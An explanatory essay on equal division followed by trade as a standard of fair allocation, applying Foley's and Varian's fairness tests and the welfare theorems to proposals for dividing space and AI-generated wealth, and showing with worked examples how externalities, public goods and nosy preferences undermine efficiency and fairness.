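# Externalities, public goods and nosy preferences as obstacles to dividing the world into private shares

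## Equal division followed by trade, and what it promises

Equal division followed by trade is a method of dividing resources among people who want different things. Everyone receives the same endowment and may trade parts of it at common prices. Each person then decides alone what to do with the resulting bundle, which is their share. Economists have studied the method since the 1960s as a standard of fair allocation. More recently, writers on advanced AI have taken it up as a way to decide who should own the resources of space or the wealth that AI systems produce.

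Under standard assumptions, once people have traded from equal shares, no mutually beneficial trades remain, nobody prefers another person's share to their own, and nobody is worse off than they were with the equal split. These results depend on each person caring only about their own share, but people often care about more. Someone may object to suffering on land that another person owns, or may value scientific knowledge that everyone enjoys at once. When one person's share affects how well another person's preferences are satisfied, other than through prices, economists call the effect an externality or spillover. Spillovers are the main obstacle to dividing the world into private shares.

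### Proposals to divide space and the gains from AI

The best-known example of the method comes from political philosophy. In *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981), Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island who each receive the same number of clamshells. They use the clamshells to bid for the island's resources until no one would prefer someone else's purchases to their own.

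Applied to space, the same procedure would decide who owns far more than an island. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* that almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026), an online essay, proposes a smaller, more concrete version in which each person gets one nine-billionth of the Sun's energy output. Its author thinks the idea probably came from the philosopher Will MacAskill. People would owe nothing unless their solar panels collected more than their share, in which case they would have to rent the excess from others. Each person would post a price for their slice in a central database, and the state would match the panel owner with the cheapest slice still unclaimed. Most people would never build a solar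 farm in orbit and would live partly on the rent from their slice.

The most debated version appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario recommends, rather than predicts, that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario shares the gains before then by giving each person a citizen's dividend pegged to computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation.

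The scenario's epilogue and a supplement on space governance then discuss the galaxies. Alexander reports that the team kept this material out of the main text because they feared that policymakers in Washington would find galaxy auctions too strange. According to the essay *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the scheme distributes claims on space broadly and then lets the owners sell them freely, including for assets on Earth. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* puts each person's initial claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. One of the scenario's authors replied to another commenter that the epilogue is a concrete sketch, and that in practice people should by then leave most such questions to AI systems philosophically competent enough to solve them.

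The essay objects to free sale because it would let people who were rich before advanced AI buy up galaxies and keep them forever. Determining whether the fault lies in trade or in the starting distribution requires the economists' definitions.

### What counts as efficient and fair

Suppose that *n* people divide fixed supplies of several goods. The list ω gives the total supply of each good, and the bundle xᵢ gives the amount of each good that person *i* receives. An allocation is a list of bundles, one for each person. It is feasible if the bundles together use no more of any good than exists. The number uᵢ(xᵢ) measures how much person *i* likes the bundle xᵢ.

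The notation uᵢ(xᵢ) already contains the assumption on which everything else rests, that how well things go by a person's own standards depends only on that person's bundle. In principle, it could depend on everybody's bundles, as in Uᵢ(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

An allocation is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Efficiency puts no limit on inequality. Giving everything to one person is efficient, as long as that person has a use for all of it.

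Duncan Foley, in *Resource Allocation and the Public Sector* (1967), proposed the fairness test that economists now call envy-freeness, which requires that no one prefer another person's bundle to their own. In symbols, uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xⱼ) for all people *i* and *j*. Envy is a technical term here and does not imply resentment. Each person compares bundles by their own tastes, so the test avoids having to weigh one person's happiness against another's, which is a difficulty for many theories of justice.

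The fair-share guarantee requires that everyone end up at least as well off as under an equal split, that is, uᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(ω/n).

Hal Varian, in *Equity, Envy, and Efficiency* (1974), called allocations "fair" if they are both envy-free and efficient, and used markets with equal incomes to show that such allocations exist. In a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, each good has a price, each person gets the bundle they rank highest among those that cost no more than one equal endowment, and purchases of each good add up to its supply. Nobody is large enough to move the prices on purpose.

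Such prices exist under fairly mild conditions: the goods are divisible, people want more of them, their rankings of bundles have no sudden jumps, and they like a mixture of two bundles at least as well as the worse of the two. If the goods are indivisible, such prices may not exist. When two people with equal incomes both want the only object for sale, either both can afford it or neither can, so no price leaves exactly one buyer.

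### Three short proofs

The fair-share guarantee follows from the budget. The equal-split bundle ω/n costs exactly what each person has to spend, so person *i* could have kept it. Since *i* chose xᵢ, *i* must like xᵢ at least as well. But *i* can keep only their own equal portion and cannot make the others keep theirs, so the argument compares *i*'s purchase with a world where *i* alone stays at ω/n and everyone else trades. It assumes that this world is as good for *i* as the equal split, which is true only if *i* does not care what the others hold.

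Envy-freeness follows from equal incomes. Person *i* could afford xⱼ but bought xᵢ, so *i* likes xᵢ at least as well as xⱼ. Here, inferring the absence of envy from a market choice requires the assumption that *i* cares only about *i*'s own bundle. Person *i* chose while taking everyone else's purchases as given. If *i* also cares about those purchases, the choice shows which bundle *i* would buy given them, but not whether *i* would rather be in *j*'s position.

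The equilibrium is efficient by the first welfare theorem, which also holds when incomes are unequal. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that some feasible allocation *y* makes at least one person better off than the equilibrium does and no one worse off.

1. A person who is better off under *y* must hold a bundle there that costs more than their income. Otherwise they would have bought it in the first place.
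2. A person who is exactly as well off under *y* must hold a bundle that costs at least their income. A cheaper one would have left money over for a little more of something they want, and so for a bundle better than the one they chose.
3. Added together, the bundles in *y* therefore cost more than all the incomes combined, and the incomes combined equal the value of the total supply.
4. But *y* is feasible, so its bundles contain no more of any good than exists and cannot cost more than the total supply. This is a contradiction, and no such *y* exists.

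Step 1 relies on the assumption to infer that anyone who is better off holds a bundle they would have bought. If a person would gain from a change in a neighbour's bundle while their own stayed the same, their own bundle would cost no more than before. The sum in step 3 then need not exceed the value of the supply, so the contradiction doesn't follow. Step 2 fails in the same way.

### Ana and Ben

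In a simple example, two people, Ana and Ben, divide one unit of each of two goods. Ana values good 1 at 3 per unit and good 2 at 1 per unit, while Ben values good 1 at 1 and good 2 at 3. Neither minds what the other holds, so *d*, Ana's loss per unit of good 2 that Ben holds, is zero.

The equal split gives each of them half a unit of each good. Ana gets 1.5 from her half of good 1 and 0.5 from her half of good 2, for a total of 2. Ben's total, calculated the same way, is also 2.

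Ana and Ben can now trade, with both goods priced at 1. Each half-and-half endowment is worth 1. A unit of money gives Ana 3 in satisfaction when spent on good 1 and 1 when spent on good 2, so she sells her half unit of good 2 and buys the other half of good 1. Ben does the reverse. Ana ends with all of good 1 and Ben with all of good 2, and each has a satisfaction of 3.

No other price ratio would work. At prices of 2 for good 1 and 1 for good 2, for example, each endowment would be worth 1.5. Ana could then afford only three quarters of a unit of good 1, while Ben would try to buy one and a half units of good 2 when only one exists.

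All three standards hold at the outcome. Ana's and Ben's satisfactions have both risen from 2 to 3, so each gets more than the fair-share guarantee. Neither envies the other, because each would get only 1 from the other's bundle. No unit of either good can yield more than 3 to anyone, so the two satisfactions can never sum to more than 6. They now sum to exactly 6, so the outcome is efficient, since raising either person above 3 would push the other below 3.

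The table compares this outcome with three others. In the last row, Ana starts with nine tenths of each good and Ben with one tenth, and then they trade. The price of good 1 settles at three times the price of good 2. Ben sells his tenth of good 1 and ends with 0.4 of good 2, while Ana ends with all of good 1 and the rest of good 2.

| Allocation | Ana | Ben | Efficient? | Envy-free? | Fair-share guarantee? |
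|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no trade | 2 | 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal split, then trade | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ana holds everything | 4 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Ana starts with nine tenths, then trade | 3.6 | 1.2 | Yes | No | No |

In that last case trade triples Ben's satisfaction, from 0.4 to 1.2, without reducing Ana's. He is still far below the 2 that an equal split would have given him, and he would get 2.8 from Ana's bundle. Trade from an unequal start is efficient and leaves nobody worse off, but it does not remove the inequality.

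### Unequal wealth and the dispute over AI 2040

This is close to what *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue* objects to. People may start with equal claims on space, but they also bring their existing wealth to the market, and that wealth is very unequal. The proofs of envy-freeness and of the fair-share guarantee require equal total budgets, so they don't apply when equal claims are added to unequal wealth.

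How far the scheme then departs from equal incomes depends on what the claims are worth. Suppose one person owns assets worth 10 on Earth and another owns nothing. If each claim on space is worth 100, their budgets are 110 and 100, and the result will be nearly fair. If each claim is worth 1, their budgets are 11 and 1. The commenter who put the initial claim at a ten-billionth of the reachable universe takes something like the first view, and doubts that there is enough money on Earth to make more than a small minority sell. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* in effect answers with the precedent of Russia's privatisation, in which ordinary citizens received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade. The precedent seems to outweigh the commenter's doubt, because a claim's price depends on what its owner will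 accept for it, and people may accept little for a galaxy they cannot imagine using, whereas the proofs assume that sellers know what they are selling.

The essay also argues that the stakes differ from those of ordinary inequality in luxuries. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and that energy sustains life, so the owner of a single galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner. The author would prefer to ban selling the shares, pledging them as collateral, or leasing them for a thousand years. The essay concedes that this would block trades that benefit both sides, such as the one in the Ana and Ben example, where both would stay at 2 when each could have had 3. The author accepts such a loss when people would be selling their own future, as the law already does when it forbids them to sell themselves into slavery, and expects that nearly everyone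 would find some use for their share.

A milder remedy delays part of the division. The essay says the space supplement considers making everyone wait before they may sell, and also releasing resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. The essay would allocate only the first thousand light-years at the outset and leave each further shell to a later competition or civic process. One reader objected that people could win the later rounds by cloning themselves, and the author replied that the rules could count a person's clones as a single claimant. *Splitting the Sun Equally* raises the same problem with simulated people, one of whom might run a million copies to manipulate the market in sunlight. Equal division needs a rule for who counts as a claimant, because each share is the total supply divided by the number of claimants.

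These quarrels concern who starts with what and who may sell. A separate assumption is that people care only about their own share, and the proposals themselves do not keep to it. *Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests heavy fees for anyone who blocks the light of an inhabited planet, and notes that panels in a tight orbit cast shadows on those further out. Participants in the discussion of *AI 2040* mention that its plan for space includes rules against slavery and torture, which would bind owners inside their own shares. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) quotes the scenario's supplement, which suggests enforcing property rights by having every probe sent to colonise a star carry a superintelligent guardian that might stop the colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought would also have the guardian prevent the creation of astronomical amounts of suffering.

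A commenter on *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about dividing the universe among people with different values, thinks such a division would probably satisfy most people, but that some utopias are "mutually net negative". In the commenter's example, one person regards the natural world as a pit of suffering, and another regards life in a fully AI-managed environment as a kind of torture for everyone in it. If each gets half the universe, each will count the other's use of their half as a loss.

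## Kinds of spillover between shares

In that example, each person objects to what the other does even if none of it reaches them, so no wall or distance would remove the losses. Economists more often study externalities such as smoke and noise, which a border can sometimes keep out. Giving people separate shares therefore stops some spillovers but not others.

### Physical effects and price effects

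A physical externality is a change that one person's activity causes in another person's living or working conditions. Noise, pollution and danger are the usual examples, but the effect can also be welcome. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, mentions the bee-keeper whose bees feed on a neighbour's apple blossom and pollinate the trees. Harmful effects rarely come from malice. People give noisy parties because they enjoy them, and firms pollute because avoiding it would cost money.

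These effects can change what people are able to do with their own share. In one of Hammond's examples, a household near a noisy airport needs better insulation to sleep peacefully, so it uses part of its share to offset the noise.

People who trade also affect each other through prices. Suppose Cara joins Ana and Ben, has the same tastes as Ben, and brings half a unit of each good. Two people now want good 2 and only one wants good 1, so good 2 costs twice as much as good 1. Ben can now trade his half unit of good 1 for only a quarter of a unit of good 2, instead of half a unit, so his satisfaction falls from 3 to 2.25. Ana can now trade her half unit of good 2 for a whole unit of good 1, so her satisfaction rises from 3 to 4.5. Cara's arrival makes Ben worse off, but once the three have traded, no further exchange could help one of them without hurting another.

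Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, explain why such "pecuniary" externalities do not by themselves make a competitive market inefficient. When a price rises, sellers gain what buyers lose. People also adjust how much they buy and sell, but they had already chosen the best amounts for themselves, so they gain almost nothing by adjusting to a small price change.

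The argument requires complete markets, in which people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against every event, and know what they are buying. Greenwald and Stiglitz think that practically every real economy lacks such markets. For instance, if buyers know only the average quality of the goods on sale, each bad item lowers the average by which they judge all of them. Lee and Zeckhauser, in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter When Contingent Claims Markets Are Incomplete*, trace the problem to missing contracts that would pay out only if a certain event happens. A market in galaxies might well lack some of these contracts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that even a very advanced society might be unable to tell whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Owners who could not insure against that would be trading in an incomplete market.

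### Public goods and shared features

A public good, such as street lighting, is one that a person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that nobody can be excluded from. Some public goods, called moral public goods, matter even to people who never use them. For example, someone may be glad that a species survives without wanting to see it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* says it is reasonably likely that people will continue to have widely shared goals of this sort alongside idiosyncratic ones.

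Hammond treats public goods and physical externalities as parts of a single "public environment", *z*, which everyone experiences together. In simplified form, person *i*'s satisfaction is Uᵢ(xᵢ, z), where *z* is the sum of what everyone adds to the environment, whether smoke or parkland. The main difference is that public authorities typically provide public goods, while externalities are by-products of what private people and firms do. Some people may value a part of *z* that others dislike.

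A shared feature is a fact about the world that takes one value for everyone. With an ordinary public good, people mostly agree that more would be better and disagree about how much to buy and who should pay. With a shared feature, they may want values that exclude each other. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would mourn if the Third Temple never rose there, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque came down to make room for it. Giving each side a large plot somewhere else would satisfy neither.

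### Nosy preferences

A nosy preference is about what happens within another person's share, and a person can hold it even if nothing physical crosses the border. It differs from distress at hearing about what happens there. If Ana objects to Ben's conduct itself, Ben cannot satisfy her preference by keeping the conduct secret, though secrecy would spare her the distress of hearing about it.

The essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* contrasts "exit", where each person withdraws into a private bubble and shapes it as they like, with "voice", where each person pulls the whole world very slightly in their preferred direction. Private shares give people exit, but not the voice that someone with nosy preferences wants.

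Such a person may care about different things in another's life. Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, distinguish concern for what others consume, for how well off they are, and for what they could have chosen. If Ben's tastes change while his consumption stays the same, this affects someone who cares about his well-being but not someone who cares only about what he consumes. If Ben gains options that he never uses, this matters only to someone who cares about his opportunities. A childless person who wants every family to be able to afford child care, whether or not the family uses it, has a preference about opportunities. If they cared only about well-being, cheaper child care would please them only if more children attended.

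People can also envy others' opportunities. In another example from Dufwenberg and colleagues, Eve spends a large budget on apples, to which Adam is allergic. He doesn't want her apples, but he may still envy her budget, because he could have bought more pears with it.

Spillovers also depend on motive. A benevolent person gains when others do well, a spiteful person loses, and an envious person loses only while others are ahead. Envy here means the motive, not the technical envy of the envy-freeness test. The table applies simple versions of the formulas that Dufwenberg and colleagues discuss to someone whose own bundle is worth 3. The benevolent person adds half the other's well-being to that 3, the spiteful person subtracts half of it, and the envious person subtracts half the amount by which the other is ahead.

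| Other person's well-being | Benevolent | Spiteful | Envious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The envious person wants the other to fall from 5 to 3 but gains nothing from a further fall, whereas the spiteful person gains from any further fall too. In practice it may be hard to tell where envy should begin, because there is no agreed way to compare people's well-being. Dufwenberg and colleagues suggest avoiding the comparison by saying that Adam envies Eve when he prefers her bundle to his own.

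Moral convictions do not fit in the table, because they need not depend on how well off the other person is. Someone who thinks it is wrong to keep animals in misery objects however rich or happy the owner is. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) similarly discusses political and moral preferences separately from altruistic and antisocial ones. Moral convictions can concern consumption, such as the belief that nobody should own slaves, or opportunities, as in the case of child care.

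### Separable preferences can still contain spillovers

Economists often assume that preferences about others are separable, a term that is easy to misread. Separable preferences have the form

u = V(m(own bundle), others' bundles).

Here *m* measures how good a person's own bundle is for them, leaving everyone else aside. *V* combines this with what others hold, and always rises when *m* rises. The person may care a great deal about others, but what others hold doesn't change how the person ranks their own possible bundles.

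Ana's preferences are separable even when *d* is greater than zero. If she holds a₁ of good 1 and a₂ of good 2, and Ben holds b₂ of good 2, her satisfaction is

u = 3a₁ + a₂ − d·b₂.

The first two terms are her *m*. With Ben's bundle fixed, she would give up a unit of good 2 for anything more than a third of a unit of good 1, whether *d* is 0 or 100. But once she and Ben have traded and he holds all of good 2, she gets 3 − *d* instead of the 3 she got before. The spillover lowers her satisfaction but doesn't change how she ranks her own bundles. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that in a competitive market, people with separable preferences who always want more for themselves buy exactly what selfish people with the same *m* would buy. An observer therefore could not learn *d* from Ana's purchases.

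With only two people, Ana might buy good 2 just to keep it from Ben. Separability does not rule this out, because it concerns how she ranks her own bundles when Ben's is fixed. In a large market this motive mostly disappears, because one buyer's purchases hardly affect what anyone else gets.

The household near the airport has non-separable preferences, because more noise makes insulation more valuable to it relative to other goods. Physical externalities often work this way. Moral objections are more likely to be separable, because cruelty in a distant galaxy gives Ana no reason to change how she ranks apples and pears. However, the formula with *d* does not depend on the reason for her loss, so good 2 could be coal that Ben burns upwind of her or land on which he does something she finds abhorrent.

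### Six cases

The table sorts six cases by kind, and by whether moving the shares further apart would help.

| Case | Kind of spillover | Would distance help? |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's noise | Physical externality | Yes |
| A distant galaxy used for cruelty that no one else will see | Nosy preference | No |
| A rival's greater wealth | Nosy preference from envy, sometimes with a price effect | Not while the comparison matters |
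| The survival of one wild forest | Public good, or shared feature if some people want it gone | No |
| A religious wish that everyone worship | Nosy preference, usually from moral conviction | No |
| A risk that could destroy all shares | Physical externality that affects everyone | Only beyond the reach of the danger |

Cruelty in the galaxy harms the victims directly, and it also harms people elsewhere who care about the victims or think cruelty is wrong. Only the harm to people elsewhere is a spillover between shares, unless the victims hold shares of their own.

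A rival's wealth may do harm merely through a price effect, by making something scarce, such as land near Earth, more expensive. But a person who minds being poorer than the rival would mind even if prices stayed the same. *Stratified Utopia* argues that such rivalry need not set off a race for galaxies, because people show off wealth through the price of what they own, and distant galaxies would be cheap. It adds that if both rivals spend more and their ranking stays the same, both have wasted resources, so they have reason to agree to stop.

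The forest is a public good if everyone is glad that it exists, but it is a public bad to someone who sees it mainly as a place where animals starve and eat each other. This disagreement is also about a shared feature of the world, because the same forest cannot both survive and disappear.

A believer may want everyone to worship for their own good, but *m* measures other people's well-being by their own preferences, so an unbeliever's *m* may fall if they have to worship. If only universal worship will satisfy the believer, a single refusal anywhere leaves them unsatisfied, however many shares comply.

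Risks to all shares add up across owners. Suppose that nine billion people each do something with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everything. The chance that at least one of them destroys everything is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(9×10⁹), or about 99.99 per cent. Each owner adds almost nothing to the danger, but all of them are exposed to the total, so safety from such a risk is a public good.

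### Whether most human values can be satisfied side by side

*Stratified Utopia* is more hopeful about division than this list might suggest. It distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values need modest resources near Earth, while exotic values can use distant galaxies. The essay calls this difference "resource compatibility".

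The essay's numerical example is Ana and Ben's trade with stronger tastes. Each side values the whole of its favoured resource at 100 and the whole of the other at 1. Splitting both resources equally gives each side a value of 50.5. If the mundane side instead takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, each gets 100.

The author gives only a 45 per cent chance that the two kinds of value will still want different resources when the division takes place. There is some reason for hope, since believers attached to Mecca or the Ganges would not accept a copy elsewhere, and someone who enjoys weekend parties would hardly care if the universe were ten times larger. But people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may conclude that the here and now is not special. They may also give AI systems open-ended orders, such as to make as much money as possible, and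 so end up competing for distant resources that they never wanted for themselves.

The commenter raises a different problem with the example of a clash between people who want wild nature and people who want a fully managed world. The author replies that resource compatibility only has to hold for the values people actually have, not for every conceivable combination. People who condemn nature for its suffering usually care about the amount of suffering, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author has no good answer for someone who only wants Earth to be free of suffering, but thinks such people are rare. The commenter responds that some people abhor wild nature and others value it for its own sake, so somebody loses in any future.

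The reply explains why the two might not fight over Earth, but not why someone who cares about the amount of suffering would let others fill distant galaxies with wild ecosystems, which could contain far more of it. In the numerical example, neither side's total accounts for what the other does with its resources. If the exotic side loses *c* because of what happens on the mundane side's land, it gets 100 − *c*, and their different tastes do nothing to keep *c* small. The two sides must also be willing to leave each other alone, which the essay gives less reason to expect.

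Forethought uses "resource-compatible" in another sense, to describe two views that could both be almost fully satisfied using the same resources. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. This could satisfy nosy preferences too, because each group would approve of what happened in the other's share. But Forethought doubts that such combinations are common among views on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer someone who cares mostly about the environment. The dispute over wild nature looks at least as hard to resolve, because removing the suffering from a wilderness would require managing it so closely that it would no longer be wild.

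## How spillovers defeat the efficiency of trade

People who care about what happens in other shares may still trade exactly as if they did not. Trade then leads to the same prices and outcome as it would among selfish people, for whom that outcome would be efficient. The actual traders can sometimes improve on it, depending on what they care about in each other's shares, how strongly they care, and how much their own tastes differ.

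### Trading as if selfish

People with separable preferences buy what selfish people with the same *m*, or satisfaction with their own bundle, would buy. Dufwenberg and colleagues also prove the converse, that a person's preferences must be separable if their purchases respond smoothly to prices and income and never depend on what others have.

Trade among selfish people is efficient, so it leaves no way to raise one person's *m* without lowering someone else's. Dufwenberg and colleagues call such an outcome internally efficient. Internal efficiency leaves out what people want for or against one another, so an internally efficient outcome may not be Pareto efficient.

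The match with a selfish economy fails for a person so uncomfortable about being richer than others that they would rather leave money unspent. It also depends on firms maximising profits, but many small shareholders who envy a large one might outvote that shareholder and have the firm earn less.

Uncertainty is a more important limit, as Heidhues and Riedel point out in *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (2007). Suppose a woman dislikes being poorer than her neighbour, who will be richer than her if it rains and poorer if it stays dry. If she has already divided her spending between the two cases to maximise her own *m*, shifting a little more to the rainy case barely lowers *m*. But it narrows the gap that bothers her, so she buys more protection against rain than a selfish person would. A division of unexplored galaxies would involve similar uncertainty, because some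 would turn out to be worth more than others.

### How strong Ana's objection must be

Ana's preferences are separable and there is no uncertainty in the example, so she and Ben make the same trade whatever *d* is. The trade leaves Ben with 3 and Ana with 3 − *d*.

To see whether another allocation would be better for both, suppose Ana gives Ben some of good 1 to get back some of good 2. Each unit of good 2 that moves from Ben to Ana is worth 1 to her in itself and spares her the loss of *d*. Since she values good 1 at 3, she would give up to (1 + *d*)/3 units of good 1 for it. Ben values good 2 at 3 and good 1 at 1, so he wants at least 3 units of good 1 in return. They can both gain only if (1 + *d*)/3 is greater than 3, so *d* must exceed 8.

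| *d* | Ana's satisfaction after trade | Most good 1 Ana would pay for a unit of good 2 | Least good 1 Ben would accept | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 8 | −5 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 11 | −8 | 4 | 3 | No |

At *d* = 11, Ana could give Ben all of good 1 in exchange for 0.3 of good 2. She would get 0.3 from her own bundle and lose 11 × 0.7 = 7.7 from the 0.7 of good 2 that Ben keeps, so her total would rise from −8 to −7.4. Ben would get 1 from good 1 and 2.1 from his remaining good 2, so his total would rise from 3 to 3.1.

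Two people might well notice this opportunity and agree on the deal. But in a large market, no single buyer has a reason to pursue it. Suppose there are a hundred people like Ana and a hundred like Ben, and each Ana loses 11 times the average amount of good 2 that a Ben holds. If one Ana makes the deal alone, the average falls by only 0.003, which spares her 0.033. She also receives 0.3 of good 2, so her total benefit is 0.333, but she gives up good 1 worth 3 to her. If all hundred Anas make the deal, each has a net gain of 0.6.

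Even a large spillover therefore does not always destroy efficiency. At *d* = 8, the spillover lowers Ana's satisfaction by 8, yet no exchange would help her without hurting Ben. Efficiency is a poor guide to how badly Ana fares. The fairness guarantees fail in this example at much smaller values of *d*.

The threshold depends on how much tastes differ. If Ana and Ben each valued their favourite good at *k* and the other at 1, Ana would give up to (1 + *d*)/*k* units of good 1 for a unit of good 2, and Ben would want *k* units in return. The outcome would stay efficient until *d* exceeded *k*² − 1. This threshold is 8 when *k* is 3, 3 when *k* is 2, and 0 when both people value the two goods equally. In *Stratified Utopia*, each side values its favourite resource at 100 and the other at 1, so the threshold is 9,999. What one side does near Earth could impose a loss *d* in the thousands on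 the side that wants distant galaxies, and the division would still be efficient. Very different tastes therefore keep a private division efficient over a wide range of spillovers, but they also mean that the injured side must give up a lot of its favourite good to get any relief.

### Why small spillovers usually matter

The example has this margin because Ana and Ben each sell all of the good they value less. When *d* is zero, Ana would give up only a third of a unit of good 1 for a unit of good 2, while Ben would want three units. A spillover can harm efficiency only if it is large enough to close that gap. When people keep some of every good, there is no such gap, so even a small spillover can harm efficiency.

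Suppose each extra bit of a good is worth less than the one before, so that Ana's own satisfaction is 3 ln a₁ + ln a₂ and Ben's is ln b₁ + 3 ln b₂. Starting from an equal split of one unit of each good, they trade until Ana holds three quarters of good 1 and a quarter of good 2, and Ben holds the rest. At that point, each would swap a little of one good for the same amount of the other. Now suppose Ana also loses 1 unit of satisfaction for each unit of good 2 that Ben holds. She would give up to 1.25 units of good 1 per unit of good 2, and Ben would still accept anything slightly above 1. If she gives him 0.011 of good 1 for 0.01 of good 2, she gains about 0.005 and he gains about 0.003. Some trade would benefit them both however small Ana's loss per unit is, as long as it is above zero, although the possible gains shrink quickly as that loss gets smaller.

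Nguyen, Bonnisseau and del Mercato (2025) explain in *Pareto improving taxes with externalities* why spillovers can make markets inefficient. Each person buys a good until its price matches what a little more would be worth to them. Efficiency requires counting what that person's consumption is worth to everybody, including those who object to it, and nothing in the market makes this total equal the value to the buyer.

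Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2008), in *Pareto improving taxes*, prove that in almost every economy with separable externalities, a suitable package of taxes on goods, with the same rates for everyone, would make every equilibrium better for all. The equilibria without such taxes are therefore inefficient. "Almost every" means that the exceptions are rare coincidences, which a slight change in people's preferences would remove.

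This theorem applies only when there are more kinds of goods than people, which is unrealistic for a world of billions. The condition arises because the theorem relies on uniform taxes as the remedy. To help everyone at once, a government needs at least as many adjustable taxes and payments as there are people, and uniform taxes give it roughly one for each good. Nguyen and colleagues remove the condition by letting either the payments or the tax rates differ from person to person. They also extend the result to many preferences that are not separable. Inefficiency is therefore normal in large populations too, even if uniform taxes cannot always correct it.

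Nguyen and colleagues also use an example to show why preferences, and not just endowments, have to vary. One person is selfish and the other two are rivals, each of whose satisfaction is their own *m* minus the other's. The rivals' satisfactions always add up to zero, so no policy could make both of them better off, whatever anyone owned at the start. The market outcome is still inefficient, because if both rivals gave up goods worth the same amount of *m*, their satisfactions would not change and the selfish person could have the goods.

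These results are less damaging to the division of space than they sound. They show that some improvement exists, but it may be as small as the one in the logarithmic example. They also assume that everyone keeps some of every good. If the people who want distant galaxies have no use for land near Earth, and those who want land near Earth have no use for distant galaxies, the case is closer to the original example, and only a strong spillover makes the division inefficient.

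### Caring how well off others are

Ana objects to Ben's holding a particular good, but someone else might care only about how well off Ben is by his own standards. That person gains nothing from swaps that leave Ben's *m* unchanged, so the market's internal efficiency counts for more than it does with Ana, though the distribution can still go wrong.

Heidhues and Riedel give an example with two altruists who share two units of each of two goods. Each person's *m* is the cube root of the product of the amounts they hold, and their satisfaction is their own *m* plus 0.9 times the other's. If one person holds everything, the owner's satisfaction is about 1.59 and the other's about 1.43. If the owner gives away a tenth of a unit of each good, these rise to about 1.73 and 1.60. The first bit of consumption raises the poorer person's *m* so much that even the giver gains. Assuming each person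 holds equal amounts of the two goods, as they would after trade, the outcome is efficient only if each holds between about 0.84 and 1.16 units of each good. Outside that range, the richer person would gain by giving some away.

An equal split gives each of them one unit of each good, which is in the middle of the efficient range. In this example, altruism therefore makes the market outcome inefficient when they start out very unequal, but not when they trade from an equal split.

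The first welfare theorem, that every equilibrium is efficient, thus fails among altruists. The second welfare theorem says that every efficient allocation can be an equilibrium if people start with the right endowments, so a government could choose an efficient outcome, redistribute wealth accordingly and leave the rest to trade. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that the second theorem still holds for people who care about one another's well-being, as long as the economy satisfies a condition they call social monotonicity. This means that if there were more of every good, the extra could be distributed so as to make everyone better off, taking into account their feelings about others.

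The proof starts from an allocation that is not internally efficient, so that some rearrangement would raise everyone's *m*.

1. Carry out the rearrangement, and then take back just enough from each person to return their *m* to its old level. Some of every good is left over.
2. Nobody minds the change so far, because everyone's *m* is what it was and people care about nothing else.
3. By social monotonicity, there is a way to share the leftover goods that makes everyone better off. The original allocation was therefore not efficient.

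Every efficient allocation must then be internally efficient. The ordinary second welfare theorem gives prices and starting endowments for each internally efficient allocation, and people with separable preferences will trade at those prices just as selfish people would.

### The hateful society

Social monotonicity fails in what Dufwenberg and colleagues call a "hateful society". Two identical people share one unit of each of two goods, and each person's satisfaction is their own *m* minus twice the other's. Their satisfactions add up to minus the sum of the two *m*s, so the total is highest, at zero, when neither person consumes anything. Any other allocation makes at least one of them worse off, so consuming nothing is Pareto efficient even though both people like both goods.

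The table shows what happens if *m* is the sum of the square roots of the amounts a person holds.

| What each person holds | Each person's *m* | Each person's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each good | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| The whole of one good | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two have equal endowments and identical tastes, so they have no reason to trade, and the market leaves them in the first row. Both would prefer the last row, but neither will throw away their own goods, because that would lower their own *m* without changing the other's. Even if goods cannot be destroyed, both would be better off in the second row, where each has a less enjoyable bundle but takes pleasure in knowing that the other does too.

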